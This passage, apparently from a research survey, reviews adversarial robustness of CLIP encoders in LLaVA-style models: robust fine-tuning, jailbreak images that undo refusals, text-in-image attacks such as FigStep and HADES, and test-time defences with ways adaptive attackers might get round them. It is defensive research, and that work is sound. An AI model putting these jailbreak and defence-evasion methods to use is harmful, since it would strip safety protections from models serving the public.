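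- The robust ViT-B/16 was never tied to CLIP's embeddings, and its caption score under the ensemble was 7.3, below FARE⁴'s. It is a smaller network, which may account for part of this.
- Sim-CLIP's printed loss compares the encoder only with itself and contains no term for the original CLIP. It scored 11.2.
- TeCoA⁴ trained on the same pictures as FARE⁴ without having to match CLIP's image embeddings, and the two were about equally robust in zero-shot classification at 4/255.
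- AdvXL's encoders learned to match the output of a frozen text encoder. This is a looser constraint than FARE's, but it also ties them to an embedding space that someone else's training had fixed.

So dropping the constraint without adding data has not helped, and every large gain came with web-scale adversarial training.

In the appendix of the 2026 study, Malik and colleagues partly tested the second half of the argument, that the language model needs to adapt, by fine-tuning the whole language model around each encoder instead of using LoRA. FARE⁴'s clean COCO score was 117.9, up from 108.7 in the main results, but its score under the single attack at 4/255 was 61.1, down from 67.2. Adapting the language model thus seems to repair the damage on clean images without improving robustness. This reading is tentative because the scores for Sim-CLIP⁴ are identical in both sets of results, so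 the description of the training can't be right for every encoder.

Better fine-tuning has also raised scores only slightly. DAFT, a July 2026 method from Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ΔCLIP), beats FARE in LLaVA at 8/255 by 1.8 CIDEr points and 1.4 points of question accuracy. In the 2026 study, the web encoder beat FARE⁴ by 28.5 and 11.7 points, respectively, though under a different test. The small gains from DAFT are consistent with short fine-tuning having little room left for improvement, but they don't show whether the limit comes from the tuning being short or from keeping the encoder close to CLIP.

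The long FARE run on web pictures from the previous section's matched test would help settle this question. If the result came close to that of AdvXL's encoder, developers could get strong robustness from a plug-in encoder. If the result stayed near 13, the argument for a ceiling would be much stronger.

### Models other than LLaVA-1.5

Nearly all of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Malik and colleagues also trained an OpenFlamingo model around their web encoder and found it more robust than versions with CLIP or FARE⁴. OpenFlamingo has a different language model and feeds images into it differently, so the benefit doesn't depend on LLaVA's design. But OpenFlamingo, like LLaVA-1.5, dates from 2023 and was built on OpenAI's CLIP.

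Newer models often use other encoders, which are also vulnerable to attack. *Qwen3-VL*, an open model family from Alibaba, has an image encoder with a different architecture from CLIP's. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), attacks on the encoder of the 8-billion-parameter version reduced the model's accuracy to 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on question answering. The paper's defence leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't show what training around a robust encoder would achieve.

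There seem to be no published tests of that, and none for models whose developers trained the image encoder together with the language model instead of freezing it. Joint training moves the encoder away from the original CLIP, so the existing FARE weights would no longer fit. FARE's loss would still work, because it needs only a frozen copy of whatever encoder the model uses. Training around ΔCLIP or an AdvXL encoder would mean repeating the model's multimodal training, which for a large recent model takes far longer than the day and a half Δ²LLaVA⁸ needed.

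## 2024–2026: robust encoders against jailbreak images

Most tests of robust encoders measure how well a model describes an attacked image. Jailbreak images make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Between 2024 and 2026, three research groups tested whether a robust encoder weakens such images. It usually does, at least against the attacks they tried. But it doesn't prevent harmful answers to text-only prompts, and it helps much less when the image contains the request as readable text.

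### How a picture can undo a refusal

Safety training makes a refusal the most likely start of a language model's answer to a harmful request. The language models in LLaVA learned to refuse from text, before they were connected to an image encoder. LLaVA adds 576 vectors from the image to the prompt alongside the request. These vectors can take values that no word's vector has, so an attacker who follows the gradient can find inputs that the model never learned to refuse.

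Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by optimising a picture to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about particular groups. According to Hossain and Imteaj, the same picture works with many different requests and leads to harmful output beyond those 66 sentences. In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues argued that images are the easier way to attack multimodal models.

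Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model refuses a request 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1). An adversarial image that divides these odds by 81 lowers the refusal rate to 10%. If a robust encoder cuts the image's effect on the log odds to a quarter, the image divides the odds by only 3, and the model still refuses 75% of the time. But if the model would refuse only half the time without an attack, a more robust encoder cannot raise that rate.

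The encoder is also stable only for image changes of limited size. FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ were trained on changes of up to 4/255, while the jailbreak tests start at 16/255.

### FARE and TeCoA with 40 harmful prompts

Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-1.5 with three different encoders. They optimised adversarial images separately against each version of the model, including the one with FARE⁴. They then gave each version its own image together with 40 harmful prompts and counted the harmful answers.

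| Picture | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With ordinary CLIP, the strongest attack tripled the number of harmful answers. With FARE⁴, the number hardly changed at radii up to 32/255, eight times the encoder's training radius. At 32/255, the attack added 16 harmful answers with CLIP and three with FARE⁴, compared with a clean image, a reduction of about four fifths. At 64/255, the reduction was almost three fifths. TeCoA⁴ did equally well, so staying close to CLIP's original embeddings brings no visible advantage here.

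With a clean image, LLaVA answered about a third of the prompts harmfully whichever encoder it used. These answers come from the text of the request and the language model's weak safety training, and they account for most of FARE⁴'s 16 harmful answers at 32/255. Schlarmann and colleagues note that their method protects only the visual input and that the language model needs its own defence.

The results by topic show where the protection fails at 64/255:

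| Topic | CLIP, clean | CLIP, 64/255 | FARE⁴, clean | FARE⁴, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups (11 prompts) | 4 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Disinformation (13 prompts) | 5 | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Crime (13 prompts) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Threats to humanity (3 prompts) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With FARE⁴, the attack added ten harmful answers, six of them about identity groups, the subject of the 66 sentences used to optimise the image. Harmful answers about crime rose from one to nine with ordinary CLIP, but only from one to two with FARE⁴. At this radius, the robust encoder seems to limit the attack's spread to other topics more than it blocks the content the attacker optimised for. Optimising the image for a different topic might therefore give a different result.

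Schlarmann and colleagues call their test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because researchers are still improving jailbreak attacks. Each count also depends on a single adversarial image, and another search might find a more harmful one at the same radius, so adding prompts alone would not make the comparison reliable. On COCO captions, replacing an older attack with a better one had already cut FARE⁴'s score by more than half.

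### Toxic responses in the 2026 study

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test of the same attack in their June 2026 study, again with full access to the models. They paired adversarial images with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection used to draw toxic language out of language models. The classifier Detoxify scored each response from 0 to 1, and they counted responses above 0.5 as toxic. The web encoder in the table is AdvXL's ViT-L/14, with a LLaVA model trained around it.

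| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Web encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Web encoder, adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

When the attacker can change each pixel by up to 16/255, every robust encoder cuts the number of toxic responses by more than half. At 128/255, FARE⁴ leads to more toxic responses than ordinary CLIP, while the web encoder still leads to only about half as many as CLIP. A change of 128/255 can turn a black pixel mid-grey, so the attacker can largely redraw the picture, and FARE⁴ was trained only on changes of up to 4/255.

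Adversarial tuning of the language model lowers the web encoder's counts by only 10 to 21. The model may resist the attack slightly better, or tuning may have made it less likely to write toxic text in general. A count with clean images would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report one. The missing baseline also makes the web encoder's result hard to interpret. If about 200 of the prompts lead to toxic text without an attack, the encoder blocks nearly everything the image adds, but if hardly any do, the attack still succeeds with roughly one prompt in five.

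The labels in the middle column also conflict with earlier work. In 2025, Malik and colleagues published the same counts for CLIP, FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ as results at 128/255. They also reported the web encoder's 272, with identical figures in every category that both papers list, but for AdvXL's larger ViT-H/14. At least one set of labels must be wrong. If the 2025 radius is correct, FARE⁴ has two very different results at 128/255, 299 and 626, and only the second is worse than CLIP's.

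The 2025 results suggest how much these counts may vary. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 gave 137 toxic responses and its ViT-H/14 gave 272, although the two encoders performed almost equally under attack in captioning. The gap could come from the particular adversarial images, because each encoder was tested with only one. CLIP's count also fell from 573 to 503 as the radius grew from 16/255 to 64/255. The larger radius allows every image that the smaller one does, so the attack evidently did not find the most harmful image at 64/255.

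These counts measure toxic language, which is only part of what attackers want from a jailbreak. Of CLIP's 573 toxic responses at 16/255, 443 were obscene. Such a classifier gives high scores to responses full of swear words but may miss calmly worded instructions for a crime, so this test supplements the 40 harmful prompts but can't replace them.

### Sim-CLIP+ and images made on other models

In September 2024, Hossain and Imteaj presented Sim-CLIP+, which uses Sim-CLIP's cosine loss to defend against jailbreaks. They put the encoder into two LLaVA models without retraining the rest of either model. One uses the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the other the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, which had extensive safety training, including on attacks that people had tried.

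They prepared the adversarial images on stand-in models. For the ImgJP attack, they optimised an image on MiniGPT-4 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, then gave the LLaVA models this image as input with 25 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

| Encoder | LLaVA with Vicuna | LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 28.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 24.0% | 18.3% |
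| Sim-CLIP+⁴ | 19.3% | 15.0% |

With 25 requests, each counts for four percentage points, so Sim-CLIP+⁴ beats FARE⁴ by only about one request. The comparison with ordinary CLIP is more convincing, but it only shows resistance to images made on another model. An attacker who has the weights of Sim-CLIP+ could optimise the image against the encoder directly. In earlier tests on LLaVA models with FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴, images made on ordinary CLIP did not spoil the captions, but direct attacks did considerable damage.

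Hossain and Imteaj also tested Qi and colleagues' attack with 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using images made on the Llama-2 version of LLaVA. At a radius of 16/255, 34% of that model's responses had at least one toxic attribute with Sim-CLIP+⁴, compared with 43% with CLIP. At 128/255, the figures were 34% and 62%. The attack apparently had little effect on Sim-CLIP+⁴ at either radius. Its toxic responses may be due to the prompts alone, but there is no result for clean images to confirm this.

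With FARE⁴, the share of toxic responses fell from 48% to 36% as the radius increased from 16/255 to 128/255. The images probably had little effect on FARE⁴ either, since a stronger attack should not make the responses safer. With 100 prompts, each of these percentages has a standard error of about five points, so Sim-CLIP+⁴'s lead at 128/255 could easily be due to chance.

Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For ordinary CLIP at 16/255, Hossain and Imteaj report that 43% of responses had at least one toxic attribute but 48% had the attribute "toxicity", which is impossible because the first group includes the second. The results broadly agree with other evidence that robust encoders resist images prepared using ordinary ones, but they are too uncertain to rank Sim-CLIP+ against FARE.

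### Pictures that show the request

An attacker can jailbreak a multimodal model without optimising pixels. FigStep, a 2023 attack by Gong and colleagues, puts the harmful request into the picture as readable text. MM-SafetyBench, a set of test pictures for multimodal models, includes harmful scenes as well as text. Neither relies on a small change to a harmless picture, so an encoder that is perfectly robust within its perturbation radius can still be vulnerable to both.

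FARE's loss trains the robust encoder to match the original CLIP embedding of the clean picture. If that picture contains a written request, the embedding may include what the writing means. A perfect FARE encoder would pass any such meaning on to the language model as accurately as ordinary CLIP does, which is what the user wants when the picture shows a road sign.

Malik and colleagues studied the problem in 2025 with HADES, an attack that combines written text with a generated harmful scene. They ran a version that needs no access to the attacked model, using 600 harmful instructions on four subjects. To determine which attacks had succeeded, they used Beaver-7B, a language model that classifies answers as harmful or not. The table gives success rates in per cent.

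| Encoder | Animals | Finance | Privacy | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.0 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 | 62.4 |
| FARE⁴ | 33.7 | 52.4 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 55.9 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 31.9 | 52.4 | 66.1 | 72.7 | 55.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 30.2 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 65.1 | 48.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 27.6 | 38.1 | 51.1 | 64.9 | 45.4 |

FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ lower the average attack success rate by only about seven points. The AdvXL encoders lower it by 14 to 17, but almost two thirds of violence-related attacks still succeed. This is much weaker protection than FARE⁴ gave against images perturbed at 16/255 and 32/255.

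The fall in the rate is surprising, since these pictures contain no small perturbation for the encoder to resist. It may happen because robust encoders are worse at reading text. On clean pictures from TextVQA, which asks about text in images, the LLaVA models in this study answered 44.1% of questions correctly with CLIP, 33.4% with FARE⁴ and about 25% with either AdvXL encoder. A model that can't read the request may give an irrelevant, harmless answer, which counts as a failed attack even though the model hasn't refused anything.

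Poor reading doesn't explain all of the difference. Sim-CLIP⁴ scored 24.9% on TextVQA, about the same as the AdvXL encoders, but attacks on it succeeded as often as attacks on FARE⁴. Malik and colleagues had also trained LLaVA around the AdvXL encoders, which may have changed how the language model responds to harmful requests. AdvXL's ViT-L/14, the web encoder of the 2026 study, would be a useful test because it reads almost as well as CLIP. If attacks on it succeeded as often as attacks on CLIP, poor reading would be the likely explanation, but the 2026 study did not repeat the HADES test.

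At large radii, perturbed images may begin to show writing, as in Wang and colleagues' attacks on Δ²LLaVA at 16/255. A robust encoder ignores many meaningless pixel changes, so the most effective changes left to the attacker at this radius may be ones that mean something to the model, and writing can convey a sentence directly. Wang and colleagues were trying to force specific captions, but the same could happen with jailbreak images, where the attacker doesn't mind if letters are visible. Making encoders more robust to small changes would then push attackers towards writing their requests in the image, and robust encoders offer little protection against that.

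### Combining robust encoders with safety training

A robust encoder limits the effect of the picture, and safety training determines how the model responds to the request, so using both should work better than using either alone. Hossain and Imteaj's results with the ImgJP attack are consistent with this. The attack succeeded on 34.0% of requests with Vicuna and ordinary CLIP. Replacing Vicuna with Llama-2-Chat lowered the rate to 28.0%, replacing CLIP with Sim-CLIP+⁴ lowered it to 19.3%, and making both changes lowered it to 15.0%.

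However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Llama-2-Chat is almost twice as large as Vicuna. Hossain and Imteaj also optimised the image on a MiniGPT-4 that contains a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, so the image may work better against the LLaVA with the same language model.

In their tests with HADES, the safety-trained language model added less protection when paired with a robust encoder. They used the full version of the attack, which adds an optimised perturbation to the writing and the harmful scene. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two groups of instructions.

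| Encoder | Vicuna, violence | Llama-2-Chat, violence | Vicuna, toxicity | Llama-2-Chat, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 77.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Sim-CLIP+⁴ | 72.3 | 64.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |

With ordinary CLIP, Llama-2-Chat lowers the attack success rates by 10 to 12 points. With FARE⁴, the two language models are about equally vulnerable. With Sim-CLIP+⁴, Llama-2-Chat still lowers the rate by about eight points on violence, but hardly at all on toxicity. At least 64% of attacks succeed in every combination. A likely reason is that Llama-2-Chat learned to refuse requests typed as text, and this behavior carries over only partly to requests encoded as patch vectors from a picture.

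Developers could instead train the language model to refuse harmful requests in pictures, with the robust encoder in place. None of the three groups tried this. The adversarial instruction tuning in the 2026 study used LLaVA's ordinary questions and answers, which teach the model to answer correctly under attack rather than to refuse. With ordinary CLIP, refusal training might fail for the same reason that adversarial tuning did: a small perturbation can make a harmful picture look like a harmless one to the language model. A robust encoder would prevent this, at least for small perturbations, so a model that learned to refuse a request in one picture should also refuse it in slightly altered copies.

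The encoder's ability to read text would matter for such training. If the encoder blurs writing, some attacks fail because the model can't make out the request, but the model also has less chance to learn which requests to refuse. AdvXL's web-only encoders seem better suited to this training than FARE⁴ or the AdvXL encoders with a final ImageNet stage, because they are robust and read text almost normally.

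## 2025–2026: defences applied when the model is used

Developers can also use test-time defences, which leave CLIP's weights unchanged and alter each picture as it arrives. An attacker finds the harmful pixel values by a precise search, so changing the picture again may undo their effect. These defences need no adversarial training and reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Several appear to work as well as robust encoders when the attacker prepares pictures for the undefended model, but there is much less evidence that they withstand an attacker who knows about the defence.

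### Adversarial pictures respond oddly to noise

Xing and colleagues, whose 2025 work had measured CLIP's collapse at a radius of 1/255, proposed a defence there called test-time counterattack (TTC). It relies on a measurement of how far random noise n moves a picture's embedding, relative to the embedding's length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Here f is CLIP's image encoder. If an embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 3, τ is 0.3. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, adversarial pictures had lower values of τ than clean ones. With stronger noise, their embeddings moved disproportionately far. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and describe the attacked picture as trapped in a small toxic region.

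They explain this difference through the encoder's gradients. PGD has already pushed the image in the direction that changes the embedding most in the attacker's favour, and random noise has only a very small component in that direction. This explanation is incomplete, because random noise has an equally small component in any single direction around a clean image. The defence relies only on the measured difference, so it doesn't require a complete explanation.

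### Test-time counterattack step by step

1. The defender embeds the incoming picture, then adds random noise of up to 4/255 to each colour value and embeds the result.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, the defender assumes that the picture is clean and classifies the noisy version.
3. Otherwise PGD starts from the noise and moves the embedding as far as possible from where it was, still within 4/255. The default is two steps.
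4. The defender averages the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, giving later ones more weight. With two steps the weights are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%.
5. CLIP classifies the picture with this average added.

Step 3 uses the same objective as the attack in FARE's training. It needs no label, but nothing in it points towards the correct class. If an attack has moved a cat picture close to the dog prompt, the counterattack only moves it somewhere else, possibly nearer to the truck prompt. Xing and colleagues speculate that the encoder is expressive enough to move the picture out of the toxic region, and their evidence is the accuracy they measured.

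The threshold in step 2 limits how much the defence harms accuracy on clean pictures. The table shows the threshold's effect on average accuracy (%) over 16 datasets, with attacks at 1/255.

| Threshold for τ | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 61.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.2 | 59.8 | 39.2 |
| 0.3 | 54.2 | 43.9 |
| 0.4 | 47.8 | 44.5 |

A low threshold lets most adversarial pictures through as clean, while a high one makes the defender counterattack many clean pictures. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and raises accuracy under attack by only five.

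### How well the counterattack works

The 16 datasets include ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and sets of pet, flower, car, aircraft and satellite pictures. Xing and colleagues attacked each picture with ten steps of PGD and compared TTC with older test-time defences, which they adapted to CLIP. One of these, Hedge Defense, perturbs the picture to raise the loss for all classes at once. Another averages over nine crops and mirror images.

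| Defence | Clean | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| Nine crops and mirror images | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
| TTC, two steps | 59.8 | 39.2 | not reported |
| TTC, five steps | 56.0 | not reported | 20.6 |

Against perturbations of up to 1/255, TTC kept almost two thirds of its correct answers. It scored about the same, 38.2%, under a different attack, Carlini and Wagner's. The nine-view average scored almost as high without optimisation, though its score varied by about four points between runs.

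The result at 4/255 is less useful in practice because Xing and colleagues used five steps for this stronger attack, but advise a defender who doesn't know the attack's strength to use no more than three. Five steps also greatly reduce accuracy on clean images from some datasets, from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet and from 87.4% to 64.7% on pictures of pets.

TTC's 39.2% at 1/255 was also higher than the scores of the adversarially fine-tuned encoders in the same test (26.5% for TeCoA, 28.8% for PMG-AFT and 20.0% for FARE), but the attacker had complete knowledge of those three models and, for TTC, knew only CLIP's weights and nothing about the counterattack. The pictures used against TTC were therefore made for ordinary CLIP. Robust encoders do very well against pictures made for a different system, and those made on ordinary CLIP had no visible effect on LLaVA with FARE⁴. If the fine-tuned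 encoders had received the same pictures as TTC, they would probably have scored close to their clean accuracies, which were 40.3% for TeCoA and 51.0% for FARE, both above TTC's score.

### Tuning the prompt for each picture

*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the text side of CLIP instead. It builds on test-time prompt tuning, a 2022 technique that replaces the fixed words of a prompt such as "a photo of a" with adjustable vectors and tunes them afresh for every test picture. Because the picture has no label to learn from, the technique makes several altered copies of it, such as crops, and adjusts the vectors to make CLIP's average prediction over the copies more certain.

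Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty and is zero when one class has a probability of 100%. With $p_i$ for the class probabilities of copy i and $\bar p$ for their average over N copies,

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first term is small when every copy gives a confident prediction, and the second is small when the copies agree. R-TPT keeps only the first term because Sheng and colleagues found that the second causes conflicts under attack.

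Suppose CLIP classifies two cropped copies of an adversarial image of a cat. Cropping has broken the perturbation in the first copy, and CLIP predicts 90% cat and 10% dog. The perturbation still works in the second, and CLIP predicts 10% cat and 90% dog. The average prediction is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. Of this, 0.33 comes from the uncertainty within each prediction and 0.37 from the disagreement between them (figures are rounded). Reducing the disagreement could move the correct prediction towards the wrong one. R-TPT instead reduces the uncertainty of each prediction separately.

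That also makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, "dog", for any copy that fools it, so the way the method combines the copies matters a lot. R-TPT weights them by reliability, according to *SS-TPT* (2026), which presents a successor. SS-TPT measures the quality of each copy and uses that measure both to tune the prompt and to combine the predictions. It reportedly works well with few copies.

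Another successor, A-TPT, uses attention to find informative parts of the image that the attack left intact. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports that A-TPT with ViT-B/32 averaged 40.3% accuracy under attack on ImageNet and eight fine-grained datasets, five points more than R-TPT. It also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 57.4% to 58.6%, which adversarial fine-tuning rarely does on datasets outside its training. TTC was tested on a different set of datasets, so these scores can't be used to rank the two approaches.

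### Purifying the embedding

Purification tries to restore an attacked input to something close to the clean original. It usually works on pixels, often with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Researchers have also tried this on jailbreak images for multimodal models. CLIPure, a 2025 method, purifies CLIP's embedding of the picture instead of the pixels. The reasoning, given in *Navigating the Trade-off*, is that unnatural embeddings should be easier to recognise than unnatural pictures because embeddings have far fewer dimensions and carry more meaning.

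If p(z) measures how likely an embedding z is to come from a clean picture, CLIPure repeatedly moves the embedding in the direction that raises this likelihood:

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\log p(z)$$

where η is the step size. CLIP then classifies the result as usual. One version estimates the likelihood with a diffusion model from DALL-E 2, an image generator that had learned the distribution of CLIP's embeddings. It gives that model the empty prompt "a photo of a." because the defender doesn't know what the picture shows. A second version, CLIPure-Cos, replaces the diffusion model with a simpler cosine score.

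The theory behind CLIPure relates the risk of purification to the difference between the distributions of clean and adversarial samples, and to how steeply the likelihood changes at the adversarial sample. This theory supports purifying embeddings rather than pixels. But the method can only correct embeddings that look unnatural. If an attacker gives a cat picture an embedding typical of dog photographs, that embedding is already likely, so purification would not move it back. CLIPure also purifies only the single embedding used for classification. LLaVA reads hundreds of patch vectors instead, so it couldn't use the method without changes.

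### Random noise in front of LLaVA

In a June 2026 study, Malik and colleagues tested a much simpler defence on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, adding random noise to every input image. They tried uniform and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise against the APGD-Ensemble attack.

Their attacker knew that the defence existed. A single noisy copy gives a misleading gradient, because the next copy will carry different noise. The attacker therefore averaged the loss over several noisy copies, a technique called expectation over transformation:

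$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{n}\big[L(x+\delta+n)\big]$$

The attacker's noise covered the range that the defender used. Malik and colleagues report that the defence still raised LLaVA's performance from near zero to levels "comparable with robust models", with little loss on clean images. That comparison is imprecise, because the robust encoders' average caption scores ranged from 7 to 44 under this attack at 8/255.

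They also compared the patch vectors of adversarial pictures with those of the clean versions, after LLaVA's connecting layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.53 without noise and 0.71 with it. With Malik and colleagues' adversarially tuned model, it was about 0.95 in both cases. Noise therefore removes only part of the disturbance, but evidently enough for LLaVA to describe many pictures correctly again.

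Xing and colleagues had found that noise barely helped CLIP, even when it was four times as large as the attack. The most likely reason their result conflicts with that of Malik and colleagues is the amount of noise. Xing and colleagues never added more than 4/255 as a defence, which is in the range where they had found adversarial pictures to be falsely stable. Malik and colleagues describe their transformations as strong. They found that adversarial pictures drift further than clean ones as noise increases, which matches what Xing and colleagues saw with large noise.

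### Changing the text prompt

Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported in 2024 that different prompts could make multimodal models more robust without changing the picture or the weights. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with APGD-Ensemble instead of a single APGD attack. They tried four changes to the captioning prompt: telling the model that the picture might have been perturbed, telling it that the picture had certainly been perturbed, adding a random string at the start, and adding a random sentence at the start.

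These prompts helped very little when LLaVA used ordinary CLIP. A prompt doesn't change the patch vectors, and a warning can't help the language model recognise a horse from vectors that look like a giraffe's. The same prompts helped somewhat more with a robust encoder, whose output still contained useful information about the picture.

### Attackers who know the defence

Test-time defences have a poor record. As Xing and colleagues acknowledge, a 2022 study led by Francesco Croce, one of AutoAttack's creators, showed that attackers can get around such defences by designing attacks for them. The defence adds a calculation between the image and the model's answer, so an attacker who knows the defence can include that calculation in the search for an adversarial image.

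For TTC, Xing and colleagues write out what this attack would look like. The attacker maximises the classification loss after the counterattack, which one step can approximate:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\Big(f\big(x'+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\|f(x'+\delta^0)-f(x')\|\big),\,y\Big)$$

Here $\delta^0$ is the starting noise and η is the step size of the counterattack. The TTC paper says this attack may break the defence but reports no accuracy under it. TTC's 39.2% therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

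The threshold may be easier to exploit. An attacker could search for a picture that CLIP misclassifies but that responds to noise like a clean one, with τ above 0.2. The defender would then skip the counterattack and add only noise, which by itself left CLIP with 3.9% accuracy at 1/255. Such pictures might be harder to find, or the noise might more easily undo their effect, so this needs testing.

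An attack on R-TPT would have to work on most of the altered copies of the image at once. Sheng and colleagues report that R-TPT is effective against various attacks, but the relevant test would be an attack that averages the loss over crops, as Malik and colleagues averaged it over noise, and accounts for the tuned prompt.

Malik and colleagues did the most to test their defence against an informed attacker, and are the most candid about the result. They write that the gains from noise "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries" and recommend noise as a practical defence against attackers who don't know how the picture is processed at inference. They call this setting black-box, although the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. Their attacker already averaged over noise, so the difference between it and a fully adaptive attacker is probably effort. Averaging over a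 few noisy copies guides the attack only roughly, and using more copies and more steps makes it more accurate.

Keeping a defence secret has some practical value, because someone who posts an adversarial picture for unknown assistants can't know which of them add noise or crop the picture. But a company can't rely on secrecy for long if users can send it many pictures and study the answers, and a developer who publishes the whole system can't keep the defence secret at all.

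### Cost at inference

A robust encoder needs extra computation only during training, whereas test-time defences need it for each image they process. The table compares their computation with that of ordinary classification, which takes one forward pass through the image encoder and uses precomputed text embeddings. The counts are derived from the steps of each method, because Xing and colleagues note that TTC adds computation but give no timings.

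| Defence | Extra work for each picture |
|---|---|
| Robust encoder | none |
| Random noise | almost none |
| TTC, picture judged clean | 1 forward pass |
| TTC, two steps | 3 forward and 2 backward passes |
| TTC, five steps | 6 forward and 5 backward passes |
| Nine crops and mirror images | 8 forward passes |
| R-TPT | 1 forward pass for each further copy, plus forward and backward passes through the text encoder for every class |

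R-TPT needs more computation as the number of classes grows. Its prompt changes with every image, so the text embeddings can't be computed in advance. For ImageNet, the text encoder has to process 1,000 prompts for each image.

TTC takes little compute for occasional use but a lot for a large service. If a forward and a backward pass take equal compute, counterattacking about 11 million pictures uses as much as all of FARE's fine-tuning on the same encoder. In LLaVA, adding noise requires almost no extra compute, since the language model uses most of the total.

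### Adding a test-time defence to a robust encoder

Xing and colleagues also ran TTC on fine-tuned encoders. These encoders respond so little to noise that τ no longer separates clean from adversarial images, so the defender must also keep the original CLIP to compute τ. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 1/255, averaged over the 16 datasets.

| Encoder | Without TTC | With TTC |
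|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 61.5 / 2.7 | 59.8 / 39.2 |
| TeCoA | 40.3 / 26.5 | 39.8 / 29.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 / 28.8 | 41.9 / 30.8 |
| FARE | 51.0 / 20.0 | 49.9 / 33.9 |

TeCoA and PMG-AFT gain only two or three points from TTC. Xing and colleagues attribute this to adversarial fine-tuning, which makes the encoder far less sensitive to changes in pixels and so makes the counterattack less effective. They recommend using such fine-tuning sparingly, although they also identify the reduced sensitivity as the probable source of these encoders' robustness. That robustness holds against an attacker who knows the whole model, but nobody has shown the same for TTC.

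FARE's gain of almost 14 points is harder to interpret because TTC may just have made up for weak training. This FARE encoder was trained with only two PGD steps, which probably weakened FARE in other comparisons too. A properly trained FARE encoder would be even less sensitive to small changes and might gain as little as TeCoA did.

The LLaVA experiments suggest the same. With the robust model, noise moved the features of clean and adversarial images by similar amounts, and Malik and colleagues found only small additional gains.
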